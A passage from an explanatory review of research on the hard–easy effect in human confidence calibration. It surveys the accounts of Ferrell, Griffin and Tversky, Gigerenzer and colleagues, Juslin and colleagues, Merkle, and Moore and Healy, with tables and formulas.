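Suantak and colleagues had also found that overconfidence changed to underconfidence at about 75% correct. This does little to settle the dispute, because random error on a scale from 50% to 100% also tends to put the crossover near 75%, the middle of the scale, while Ferrell's model allows it to be almost anywhere. The objection about accuracy is weaker against Keren's rings and the coin experiments, because the difficulty there did not depend on anyone's score. The coin experiments are more secure than Keren's, because their correct probabilities come from a formula and contain no sampling error.

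### What should happen if judges know the difficulty

The two main accounts make different predictions about judges who learn how hard the questions are. If fixed cut-offs are the whole problem, this information should help a lot, provided people have the motivation and skill to use it. In the constructed example, a judge who learns that accuracy on the next test will be 60% should raise the cut-off for saying 79% from $x$ = 1 to about 2.7. If accuracy will be 90%, the judge should lower it to 0.5. The effect should shrink when each test is reliably labelled as hard or easy, and persist when hard and easy questions arrive in random order with nothing to distinguish them.

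Ferrell expected real adjustments to be rougher than this. He thought people would probably make their cut-offs stricter for tasks that looked hard and laxer for tasks that looked easy, but that they would start from the cut-offs they already had. If those were badly placed, an adjustment could make calibration worse.

On Griffin and Tversky's account, people would make too little use of a label stating how hard a test is. A test's difficulty is background information, like the number of spins, and people give it less weight than their vivid impression of the particular question. In another of their coin experiments, 40 students learned how common each type of coin was before they saw ten spins. This information influenced their answers, but its regression coefficient was 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the spins. When a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads before the spins, and the spins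 gave five heads and five tails, the correct answer was still 90%, but the median answer was 60%.

Telling people that they will get about half the questions right on both education and voting might lower their confidence on both, but they would presumably remain more confident about education, and the label would not explain why. Tversky notes that overconfidence greatly diminishes or disappears when people estimate how many questions they got right overall, even though they were too sure of the individual answers. People can apparently know that they are doing badly on a test without using that knowledge when they judge each answer.

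The experiment with the two types of foreign coin comes closest of these studies to directly testing whether people fail to adjust for difficulty only because they lack information. The students knew how often each type landed on heads, which was enough to show that one version was much easier. Their confidence rose by only 6 points when it should have risen by about 31, which counts against that explanation. But the students had to work out for themselves what the figures implied about difficulty, and their confidence might have risen more if they had been told that most people get these questions right.

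## The case that question selection causes it, 1991 to 2000

Ferrell's account and Griffin and Tversky's both attribute the hard–easy effect to the judge, but in the early 1990s two groups of researchers independently proposed that the questions were the main cause. The better-known version is Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting's (1991) theory of probabilistic mental models. They argued that people judge their own knowledge well when the questions fairly represent some part of the world they know, and that the questions in most experiments do not.

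### How cues produce confidence

The theory covers quick answers to questions with two options, such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 people and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer directly, with 100% confidence. Anyone else has to infer the answer:

1. They think of a larger class that includes both cities and that they know from experience, such as all large German cities.
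2. They look for a cue, meaning a fact about cities that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division.
3. If the cue doesn't distinguish the two cities, they try the next most reliable one. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so they might ask whether one of them was the capital, as Bonn then was.
4. They stop at the first cue that works, choose the city it favours, and give the cue's validity as their confidence. If no cue works, they guess and say 50%.

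A cue's validity is how often it favours the right answer when it distinguishes the two options. Among pairs of large West German cities in which only one had a Bundesliga team in 1988–89, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. The theory assumes that people have learned such figures, at least roughly, from experience. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this a bold assumption, but cite evidence that people need little effort to register how often things happen.

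Suppose a judge knows only the football cue, and its validity is 90%. The table shows what happens on four sets of 100 pairs.

| Set of pairs | Pairs where the cue works | Right answers from the cue | Right guesses | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 50 | 45 | 25 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Too many misleading pairs | 50 | 30 | 25 | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
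| No misleading pairs | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75% | 70% | −5 points |
| Random pairs of cities the judge knows little about | 10 | 9 | 45 | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The judge follows the same rule throughout and is calibrated on random pairs. If a test writer adds or removes misleading pairs, accuracy changes but confidence doesn't, which produces a hard–easy effect with a slope of −1. The last set is just as hard as the misleading one but causes no overconfidence, because the judge knows when they are guessing. On this theory, hard questions cause overconfidence only if they are hard because the usual cues mislead the judge.

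Test writers have reason to choose questions that mislead people. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that a quiz is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

### City pairs and general knowledge

To get a representative sample, a researcher has to define a natural set of questions and draw from it at random. In a selected sample, someone picks the questions by whatever criterion they like. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that had used a representative sample.

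They took the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment gave 97 other students the general-knowledge questions and 210 pairs from a new random draw of cities. Besides stating their confidence in each answer, students estimated how many of the last 50 questions they had got right. (In the second experiment, only some of them did this for blocks of 50.)

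| | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points | about 51% |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points | about 53% |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points | 52.0% |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points | 63.5% |

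Overconfidence nearly disappeared on the random pairs. By comparison, warning half of the students in the first experiment about overconfidence had no detectable effect on their confidence.

The students were still not calibrated at every level of confidence. In the first experiment, when they were certain of an answer, they were right about 91% of the time on questions about cities and 72% of the time on general knowledge. On the random pairs, they were underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top, and these errors cancelled out.

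Gigerenzer and colleagues also checked whether people are just well calibrated about cities. They picked 50 city pairs that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and people were overconfident again, so the subject did not explain the earlier good calibration. But difficulty could also explain this result, because the 50 pairs were hard as well as selected.

The second experiment also tested whether people suspect trick questions. Half of the students were allowed to report less than 50% confidence if they doubted an answer after choosing it. They did so for 1.1% of their answers, so they rarely thought that a particular question had misled them.

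### Estimates of the total score

The students' confidence in single general-knowledge answers was about 15 points too high, but their estimates of their total scores were only slightly too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this difference to the reference class that each task brings to mind. People think of German cities when they answer a question about Bonn, and of other tests they have taken when they estimate their score.

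They compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves an untypical bottle to fool him. The taster can be fairly sure about each wine, because his cues usually work, but he expects to be wrong more often than those judgements imply. Most of the students gave a similar explanation when interviewed. They had felt certain of each answer they marked 100%, but knew some of those answers would be wrong and could not tell which. Tversky claimed that neglect of weight could explain the same gap between confidence and estimated scores.

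The accurate estimates are weaker evidence than they first appear that people know how hard a test is. In the first experiment, students thought they had got slightly over half the questions right on both sets, although they scored 19 percentage points higher on the cities. They underestimated their score on the city pairs by about 9 questions in every 50. They may have expected both sets to be typical tests, and so been accurate only on the one that was. In the second experiment, however, estimates rose by about 11 points when accuracy rose by 19.

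Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that overconfidence in single answers does not violate probability theory. Many statisticians hold that probabilities describe only long-run frequencies, so for them it makes no sense to compare the probability given to a single answer with the share of answers that were right. When people instead estimate how often they were right, and researchers compare that estimate with how often they actually were, the overconfidence disappears.

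Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that people also make large, systematic errors about frequencies. In one of the studies they cite, Gluck and Bower (1988) had people diagnose 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms, with feedback after each. One of the two possible diseases was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, people estimated how often each disease went with each symptom, and they answered as if the diseases were equally common. Such errors are also a problem for the theory of probabilistic mental models, since the validity of a cue is a frequency of this kind. But people have had much longer to learn about the cities of their own country than the participants had to learn about these diseases.

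The argument about single events has little force against the second experiment, because the instructions explained that X% of the answers given X% confidence should be correct. The students knew how the researchers would score them, and they were still 15 points overconfident on general knowledge.

### Harder questions with less overconfidence

If selection is the cause, the hard–easy effect should reverse when the easier set is full of misleading questions and the harder one is not. Gigerenzer and colleagues found reversals in two earlier studies, whose authors could not explain them. Ronis and Yates (1987) compared general-knowledge questions with predictions of basketball games, which could not have been chosen for their surprising results because they had not yet been played. The predictions were harder, but people were more overconfident about general knowledge in all three response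 formats.

The other study was Keren's from 1988, which Ferrell used to test his model. People found it harder to say which side of a ring had the smaller gap than to answer general-knowledge questions, but they were less overconfident about the rings. Keren also had people identify letters shown briefly or for longer. They got 63.5% right with the shorter time and 77.2% with the longer, and their overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either case.

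However, people in the same study were considerably underconfident about rings with a large gap, which Gigerenzer and colleagues admit their theory can't explain. The theory predicts no hard–easy effect between the large and small gaps, because Keren produced both by the same procedure, but there was one.

Fischhoff and MacGregor found in 1982 that people are about as well calibrated on predictions as on equally hard factual questions. This is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If misleading questions were the main cause of overconfidence, people should have been better calibrated on the predictions.

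### Were the random pairs just easier?

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that difficulty alone could explain the main result. Students got 72% of the random pairs right and 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard–easy effect predicts more overconfidence on general knowledge. Griffin and Tversky's own comparisons of US states supported the objection, because people were overconfident about voting rates and education even though nobody had chosen those questions to mislead.

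Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, concedes that the 1991 experiments could not separate selection from difficulty. He reports two attempts from around that time to separate them. Each used two sets of randomly drawn questions that he expected to differ in difficulty. If selection is the cause, neither set should produce overconfidence.

In one study, Hoffrage asked 56 German students to compare the populations of pairs of German cities and pairs of US cities. He expected the US cities to be much harder, but the students got 76% right on both. They had never heard of many of the US cities, and could do well by choosing the name they recognised. They were 3.8 points overconfident about German cities and 3.7 points underconfident about US ones. Difficulty can't explain this difference because accuracy was the same, and selection can't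 explain it because Hoffrage chose both sets in the same random way. The students' confidence seems to have depended partly on how much they knew about the cities, even when knowing more did not make them more accurate.

In the other attempt, which worked as planned, a hundred students compared pairs of famous people and decided either who had lived longer or who was born earlier. They got 57.1% of the lifespan questions right and were overconfident by 5.2 points. On the birth questions, they got 73.5% right and were overconfident by 3.3 points. The hard–easy slope was therefore only about −0.12, compared with −0.63 for the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study.

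The theory can explain this contrast. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff counted a question as hard if the two numbers were close together. Having a football team is a poor guide to which of two cities is larger when they are almost the same size, and someone who doesn't know the populations can't tell that they are close. The hard half of the test would therefore have contained an unusually large share of misleading questions, even though nobody had picked them to be misleading. Hoffrage's lifespan questions were hard as a category, so people could have known that their cues were weak.

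### The 2000 review

Juslin and colleagues used much more data. They gathered the results available to them by June 1998 on general-knowledge questions in the half-range format, leaving out any that an experimental treatment had significantly changed. They counted a sample as representative only if the study described both a natural set and random draws from it. They classed 35 samples as representative and the other 95 as selected. Some of those 95 may have been close to representative, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

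Selected samples were usually harder, so Juslin and colleagues also compared samples matched for accuracy. They took the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% and compared them with the 29 selected samples that matched one of them in accuracy to two decimal places.

| | All selected (95) | All representative (35) | Matched selected (29) | Matched representative (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
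| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% | about 75% | about 70% |
| Proportion correct | 64% | 72% | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point | +10 points | +5 points |

Ignoring sign, the scores for all representative samples were only 3 points from zero on average, compared with 10 for the selected samples. The representative samples' average of 1 point is therefore not the result of large positive and negative scores cancelling out.

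The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts the equal confidence found in the two full groups, but this result is not strong evidence for the theory, because a judge with fixed cut-offs would also have been almost equally confident in both. In the constructed example of such a judge, an 8-point rise in accuracy raises mean confidence by only a point or two, which is within the margin of error of these averages.

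The matched comparison is much more informative. If accuracy alone determined overconfidence, the two matched groups should have been equally overconfident, but the selected samples showed twice as much overconfidence. People were about 5 points less confident on the hard representative questions than on equally hard selected ones. This resembles the football example, in which the judge is less confident when the cue rarely works than when it often misleads.

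Chance errors in measuring accuracy probably don't explain the gap. Representative samples averaged 72% correct, so one that scored 65% is more likely to have had bad luck than good. Bad luck would have made the hard representative samples look more overconfident and narrowed the gap.

A bigger concern is that Juslin and colleagues' laboratory produced 17 of the 35 representative samples, and other supporters of the selection theory produced some of the rest. The difference between selected and representative samples appeared in both Swedish and non-Swedish studies, so nationality doesn't explain it. But the Swedish comparison was mainly between Juslin's laboratory in Uppsala and one in Gothenburg, and the two might have differed in other ways. Even so, after the review, it is hard to argue that difficulty alone explains Gigerenzer and colleagues' result.

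These results do not show that selection explains the whole hard–easy effect. The hard representative samples still had 5 points of overconfidence (95% confidence interval about 3 to 7), while the theory in its simple form predicts zero. The hard–easy slope was −0.53 across all the representative samples, compared with −0.72 for the selected ones. Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to random error and the limits of the scale.

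They also argue that a real bias towards overconfidence should appear at most levels of accuracy, but they could not find any representative sample with accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. This counts against Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's idea of a selective memory search. It is much less of a problem for fixed cut-offs or neglect of weight, since both allow underconfidence on easy questions.

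Another difficulty is that a sample is representative only of the set the researcher has defined. Hoffrage notes that a cue's validity can change greatly with the minimum population a city needs to be included. For one of twelve cues, it fell from 77% to zero. Someone who had learned that cue's validity from cities of all sizes could therefore be badly calibrated on a random sample of the largest ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues left open which set people have in mind when they answer. A mismatch between that set and the researcher's might explain some of the remaining overconfidence on hard representative samples, but it could just as easily produce underconfidence.

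## How the pattern arises without a biased judge, 1994 to 2009

Even when researchers drew their questions at random, people were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, though less so than on selected questions. From 1994 onwards, several researchers argued that much of this pattern would appear even if judges made no systematic errors. Random error in people's reports or in the measurement of their accuracy could produce it. In 2008, Moore and Healy added that even a perfectly rational judge will show the pattern when unsure how hard a test is.

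### Two ways to sort the same answers

By the early 1990s, two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions about confidence. One began with Edwards's experiments in the 1960s, in which people revised their opinions as evidence came in and a formula gave the correct probability. Researchers averaged people's answers over all cases with the same correct probability and found the answers too cautious. Calibration researchers instead grouped answers by stated probability, counted how many in each group were right, and found people too bold. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that judgements that are correct apart from random error can produce both results.

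The reason is regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Very tall parents tend to have children who are less tall than they are, and very tall children tend to have parents who are less tall than they are. Confidence and accuracy behave in the same way. Suppose that eight sets of questions have the following figures:

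| | Sets with 60% accuracy | Sets with 80% accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with 60% mean confidence | 3 | 1 | 65% |
| Sets with 80% mean confidence | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Average confidence | 65% | 75% | |

Over all eight sets, confidence and accuracy both average 70%. Sorting the sets by accuracy shows 5 points of overconfidence on the hard ones and 5 points of underconfidence on the easy ones, a hard–easy slope of −0.5. Sorting the same sets by confidence instead shows underconfidence where confidence is low and overconfidence where it is high.

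Juslin and colleagues point out in their 2000 review that the interpretation depends on why the correlation is imperfect. If confidence and accuracy truly match in every set and the mismatches come only from noisy measurement, a repeat of the study would find mismatches in different sets. But if the figures in the table are exact, a repeat would find too much confidence in the same sets. Juslin and colleagues accept that this second kind of regression is a more genuine hard–easy effect, but doubt that it shows biased thinking.

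*Psychological Review*, which had published the original argument from random error, published a critique of it in 2000, titled *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* Random error still matters to anyone who relies on the reports, which is one reason for caution. In the example, someone who hears 80% should expect 75%, whatever caused the difference. A judge who knew that their reports were noisy could also correct them by giving less extreme numbers.

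### Errors at the ends of the scale

On the half-range scale, errors cannot push a report below 50% or above 100%. Suppose a judge's private opinions are always right, but each report is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A report that would fall outside the scale is set to the nearest limit.

| Private opinion | Possible reports | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
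|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 50% or 60% | 55% | +5 points |
| 75% | 65% or 85% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% or 100% | 95% | −5 points |

This judge is overconfident when they can only guess and underconfident when they know every answer. The slope is −0.2, and the score crosses zero at 75%, close to where it crosses in real data.

Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors by fitting a model to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. The model assumes that people know exactly how reliable their cues are but make a random error each time they report their confidence. The best fit had an error variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Errors of that size should produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence on a test with 100% accuracy, a slope of −0.22. The same pattern arises if each person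 is consistent but some people use higher numbers than others for the same feeling of certainty.

Reporting error also tilts the calibration curve. Answers reported at 50% are right more than half the time because some come from judges who privately thought 60%, and answers reported at 100% are sometimes wrong because some come from judges who privately thought 90%. Real calibration curves routinely show this tilt. But Ferrell's fixed cut-offs also predict that answers given 50% confidence will be right more than half the time, so the tilt doesn't show which account is correct.

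The estimate of 14 points depends on the assumption that the errors are random. Merkle reports that the same model can closely match data from Ferrell's model and from a model in which people give too little weight to the answer they rejected. He concludes that the estimated error probably includes some systematic bias. If so, a researcher who corrects for reporting error also removes part of the bias they are looking for.

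### Accuracy on both axes

The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so a graph of the score against accuracy has accuracy on both axes. If a researcher measures accuracy 5 points too high, the point on the graph moves 5 points to the right and 5 points down. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency. They illustrate it with four units, which could be four people or four subjects, such as the populations and areas of countries:

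| Unit | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |

Confidence matches true accuracy in every unit and is reported without error, yet the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1 that crosses zero at 75%.

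Studies measure accuracy less precisely than confidence, because each answer is either right or wrong. If someone has a 75% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, their measured accuracy will vary by about 6 points (one standard deviation) through luck alone. Chance in the choice of questions adds more error. Errors of the same size in confidence would partly hide the pattern.

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, introduced a simple way to break the dependency:

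1. Divide the questions on each topic into two halves.
2. Use accuracy on the first half to decide how hard the topic is.
3. Calculate the overconfidence score from the second half only.
4. Swap the halves and do it again.

A unit that was lucky on the first half is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. In the four-unit example, the units that seemed easy and the units that seemed hard would both have an average score of zero on the other half. When Klayman and colleagues applied the method to eight general-knowledge topics, they no longer found a significant hard–easy effect.

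The split-half method removes the false part of the effect, but it can also understate the true part. Half a test measures difficulty less precisely than a whole test, and imprecision on the horizontal axis flattens even a real slope. For example, if the true slope is −0.5 and a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy is due to chance, the method will give a slope of about −0.38 on average.

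Juslin and colleagues also plotted the overconfidence score against mean confidence, which contains less error than accuracy does. The slope was not reliably different from zero for either representative or selected samples. The representative samples were scattered around a score of zero at every level of confidence, and the selected samples around a positive score. This is not conclusive evidence against a real hard–easy effect. As the example with eight sets shows, sorting by confidence instead of accuracy tends to reverse the pattern, so it could cancel out a real effect.

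### What the corrections leave

In their 2000 review, Juslin and colleagues then corrected for the ends of the scale and for linear dependency, but only in the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, because the corrections needed the original answers.

| Data | Hard–easy slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All selected samples (95) | −0.72 | −0.82 to −0.62 |
| All representative samples (35) | −0.53 | −0.68 to −0.38 |
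| The laboratory's own representative samples (17) | −0.63 | −0.94 to −0.32 |
| The same, corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 | −0.72 to −0.10 |
| The same, corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | −0.69 to −0.15 |
| The same, corrected for both | −0.20 | −0.47 to +0.07 |

Each correction removed about a third of the slope, and together they removed about two thirds. The remaining slope was not statistically significant. It amounts to 3 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence on a test with 100% accuracy. Without corrections, the figures for all the selected samples were 20 and 17 points.

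However, the last interval includes slopes almost as steep as the uncorrected −0.53 for all representative samples, so the result is compatible with a moderate effect or with none. Seventeen samples are not many, and swapping the halves gave 34 points on the graph but no new answers. Both corrections can also remove some of a real effect, for the reasons above. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because each correction relies on assumptions that are hard to check, and the errors may add up.

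They nevertheless say that their results, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's account and remove the main support for Ferrell's. This goes too far, because some of the best evidence for those accounts comes from experiments whose results the corrections hardly change. In Griffin and Tversky's experiment with two types of foreign coin, for example, there was no error in measuring accuracy, and the students' median answer on the easy version was still 22 points too low. Reporting errors with a standard deviation of 14 points cannot explain a gap that large, because they would lower the average answer by only about 6 points at the top of the scale and would hardly change the median.

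The corrections weaken the usual evidence from general-knowledge tests more severely. A slope of −0.6 on such a test may come mostly from reporting error and luck, so a researcher has to rule these out before attributing it to bias in the judge.

### Why almost every experiment finds the effect

In 2009, Merkle went further and argued that almost any realistic experiment will find a hard–easy effect, so finding one reveals nothing about the judge. His argument starts from the definition of the score. Let $d$ be the proportion correct on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is $f - d$. A hard–easy effect means that across tests the score tends to fall as $d$ rises, so the covariance between them is negative. That covariance is

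$$\mathrm{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \mathrm{cov}(d,f) - \mathrm{var}(d) = \mathrm{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{corr}(d,f) - \mathrm{sd}(d)\bigr].$$

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the sign depends on the part in square brackets. A correlation cannot be greater than 1, so that part must be negative whenever $\mathrm{sd}(f)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{sd}(d)$. The effect must therefore appear if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

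Dividing the covariance by $\mathrm{var}(d)$ gives the slope:

$$\text{hard–easy slope} = \mathrm{corr}(d,f)\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(f)}{\mathrm{sd}(d)} - 1.$$

In the 2000 review, the representative samples had a standard deviation of 4 points for confidence and 7 for accuracy. Even if confidence and accuracy had been perfectly correlated, the slope would have been about −0.43. The selected samples had standard deviations of 4 and 8 points, so with perfect correlation their slope would have been −0.5. Most of the effect in both groups therefore follows from confidence varying less than accuracy.

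At the other extreme, a judge whose confidence is unrelated to the questions has a correlation of zero and a slope of −1. Merkle gives the example of a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

This does not yet explain why accuracy varies more. It could be because people are insensitive to difficulty, which is what earlier researchers had claimed. To show that no insensitivity is needed, Merkle used a version of the error model from the 2000 review. For each question, the judge has a private confidence $t$, which is exactly the chance that their answer is right. The reported confidence is $t$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. All the questions on all the tests come from the same pool. For a test of $K$ questions,

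$$\mathrm{var}(d) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(t) + E[t(1-t)]}{K}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(t) + \sigma^2}{K}.$$

Both expressions contain $\mathrm{var}(t)$, because one test may happen to include more questions that the judge knows than another, which affects both confidence and accuracy. The term $E[t(1-t)]$ is the average contribution of luck. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, the variance of the outcome is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. This variance is greatest for pure guesses, at 0.25, and is zero when the judge is rightly certain.

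Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy whenever

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)].$$

If private confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is about 0.167. Published estimates of $\sigma^2$ are between 0.015 and 0.03. Reporting errors would need a standard deviation of 41 percentage points to break the condition, and the estimates correspond to 12 to 17 points. The condition also holds for less even distributions. When many answers are guesses and many are certainties, for example, the right-hand side is 0.145.

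Merkle checked the result with 353,495 simulated datasets, each containing 1,000 tests of 50 questions. Confidence reports could not go beyond the ends of the scale. The hard–easy effect appeared in all but 146 datasets, and in each of those the simulated judge was nearly certain about almost every question.

### Perfect judges and longer tests

The condition holds even when $\sigma^2$ is zero, so a perfect judge also shows the effect. This judge's accuracy on any particular test is their mean confidence plus a little good or bad luck, and their overconfidence score is that luck with its sign reversed. When the judge is lucky, the test looks easy and the judge seems underconfident. Bad luck has the opposite effect.

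If private confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the slope for a perfect judge is about −0.89, steeper than for any group of people in the 2000 review or in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study. The slope is this steep because all the model's questions come from one pool, so only chance makes one test harder than another. In most real experiments, some tests are harder for reasons other than chance.

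Luck also averages out as tests get longer. If all the tests come from one pool, the overconfidence scores get smaller but the slope stays the same, because chance differences in accuracy shrink at the same rate. If the tests truly differ in difficulty, the slope shrinks too.

Suppose a perfect judge takes many tests. On half of them the judge has a 65% chance of getting each question right and says 65% every time. On the other half the chance is 85% and the judge says 85%. A researcher who plots overconfidence against accuracy will find these slopes on average:

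| Questions per test | Typical effect of luck on accuracy | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | −0.64 |
| 50 | 6 points | −0.26 |
| 200 | 3 points | −0.08 |
| 500 | 2 points | −0.03 |

On tests of ten questions, a perfect judge looks about as insensitive to difficulty as real people do. With 500 questions per test, the effect almost disappears. The slope is still negative, so Merkle is right that its sign cannot distinguish a good judge from a bad one. The size of the slope can distinguish them if the tests are long and differ in difficulty, because a judge with fixed cut-offs would still have a slope of about −0.7 on the longest tests.

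Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study, which gave each person 250 hard and 250 easy questions, comes close to meeting these conditions. Luck would change a person's accuracy on each half by about 3 points, while accuracy on the two halves differed by 24 points on average. Luck also did not affect which half counted as hard. A perfect judge should therefore have had a slope close to zero, but the untrained people had a slope of −0.63.

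The ends of the scale could account for about −0.2 of that, if reporting errors were as large as the 2000 review estimated. Misleading questions in the hard half probably account for some of the rest. But the experts took the same test and had a slope of only −0.40, so some of the difference between the groups must come from the people themselves. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only eight experts and 12 untrained people.

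### Judges who don't know how hard the test is

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, offered an explanation that does not depend on short tests or on the ends of the scale. They separated three things that researchers had called overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people, and overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Confidence in a single answer mixes overestimation with overprecision, so they asked people about their total score on a quiz instead.

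In their model, a person's score is the sum of two parts. One part, $S$, is the average score on the quiz, which is high if the quiz is easy. The other, $L$, is how far the person scores above or below that average, through skill or luck. Before the quiz, the person expects $S$ to be $m$, with variance $v_S$ reflecting their uncertainty. They expect to do no better or worse than average, so their expected $L$ is zero, with variance $v_L$. Taking the quiz gives them an impression $y$ of their score, which is correct on average but contains an error with variance $v_E$.

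If all of these quantities are normally distributed, probability theory gives the best estimate of the person's own score:

$$\text{own score} = \frac{v_E}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,m + \frac{v_S+v_L}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,y.$$

The person can also use $y$ to estimate someone else's score, because finding a quiz easy suggests that other people will too:

$$\text{another person's score} = \frac{v_L+v_E}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,m + \frac{v_S}{v_S+v_L+v_E}\,y.$$

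(The paper prints the second pair of weights for a person's own score. This must be a mistake, since it would mean that someone with an error-free impression should still lean towards what they had expected, and the paper itself says they should not.)

Both estimates fall between the expected score and the impression. Suppose someone expects to get 5 out of 10, and the variances are 6 for the difficulty of the quiz, 2 for individual differences and 2 for errors in the impression. To estimate their own score, they give a weight of 0.2 to the expected score and 0.8 to the impression. For another person's score, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the average estimates when everyone gets 1 on a hard quiz and 9 on an easy one.

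| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score, for everyone | 1 | 9 |
| Estimate of own score | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Estimate of another person's score | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Overestimation of own score | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Believed advantage over the other person | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The person overestimates their score on the hard quiz and underestimates it on the easy one, although nobody with the same information could do better on average. Someone who finishes a quiz thinking they got everything right should suspect they missed a few trick questions. Over many quizzes with an average score of 5, these estimates would also average 5. The pattern appears only when a researcher who knows how hard each quiz was sorts the errors by difficulty.

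Fixed cut-offs seem more reasonable when the judge cannot tell the hard test from the easy one. Over both tests in that example, the judge was 77% confident on average and 75% correct, which is nearly calibrated. Keren's participants were in a similar position because they saw large and small gaps in random order. Ferrell says that people fail to adjust to difficulty, but people in this position may have had little information to adjust with.

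Under both accounts, reliable information about difficulty should help. If people know that the average score on a quiz will be 1, they expect to score 1 and the overestimation disappears. In Griffin and Tversky's experiment with foreign coins, students made too little use of such information, which is as hard to explain with a rational account as with fixed cut-offs.

### The experiment with 18 quizzes

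Moore and Healy tested their model on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as science and sport. The quizzes came in blocks of three, with one of each difficulty in random order. Before each quiz, the students gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after answering the questions but before seeing the correct answers.

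People expected to get 5.36 on average before a quiz, and expected exactly the same of the other person.

| | Hard quizzes | Medium quizzes | Easy quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.71 | 5.92 | 8.86 |
| Average estimate of own score | 1.50 | 5.93 | 8.64 |
| Overestimation | +0.79 | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| Overplacement | −1.36 | +0.04 | +0.48 |

The signs are as the model predicts. The model also predicts that people who are less sure of their score will lean more towards what they had expected. Consistent with this, people with wider ranges of possible scores overestimated more on the hard quizzes (correlation 0.47) and underestimated more on the easy ones (0.45).

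The errors were small compared with those on half-range tests. With scores and estimates converted to percentages, the slope between the hard and easy quizzes is only about −0.12. People had a good idea of how they had done. In a regression, their estimates depended far more on their actual score (coefficient 0.86) than on their earlier expectation (0.08).

Leaning towards the expected score may not be the only cause. The average on the hard quizzes was less than 1 out of 10, so people who were unsure of their score had far more room to err upwards than downwards. The same problem occurs at the ends of the confidence scale, and it could partly explain why the error was larger on the hard quizzes than on the easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest a different reason, that people can tell more reliably whether they have answered a question correctly when it is easy.

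People were also probably not fully rational. After several rounds with full feedback, they could have noticed that some quizzes were nearly impossible and that every block contained one. They would then have had little reason to move their estimates towards 5 after an obviously hard quiz. Yet overestimation on the hard quizzes did not decline steadily over the six blocks. It was 1.15 questions in the first block, 0.69 in the second, 0.87 in the third and 0.63 in the last. The model also does little to explain why people were too sure of their estimates in general. Ranges that they thought about 90% likely to contain a score did so only 73% of the time.

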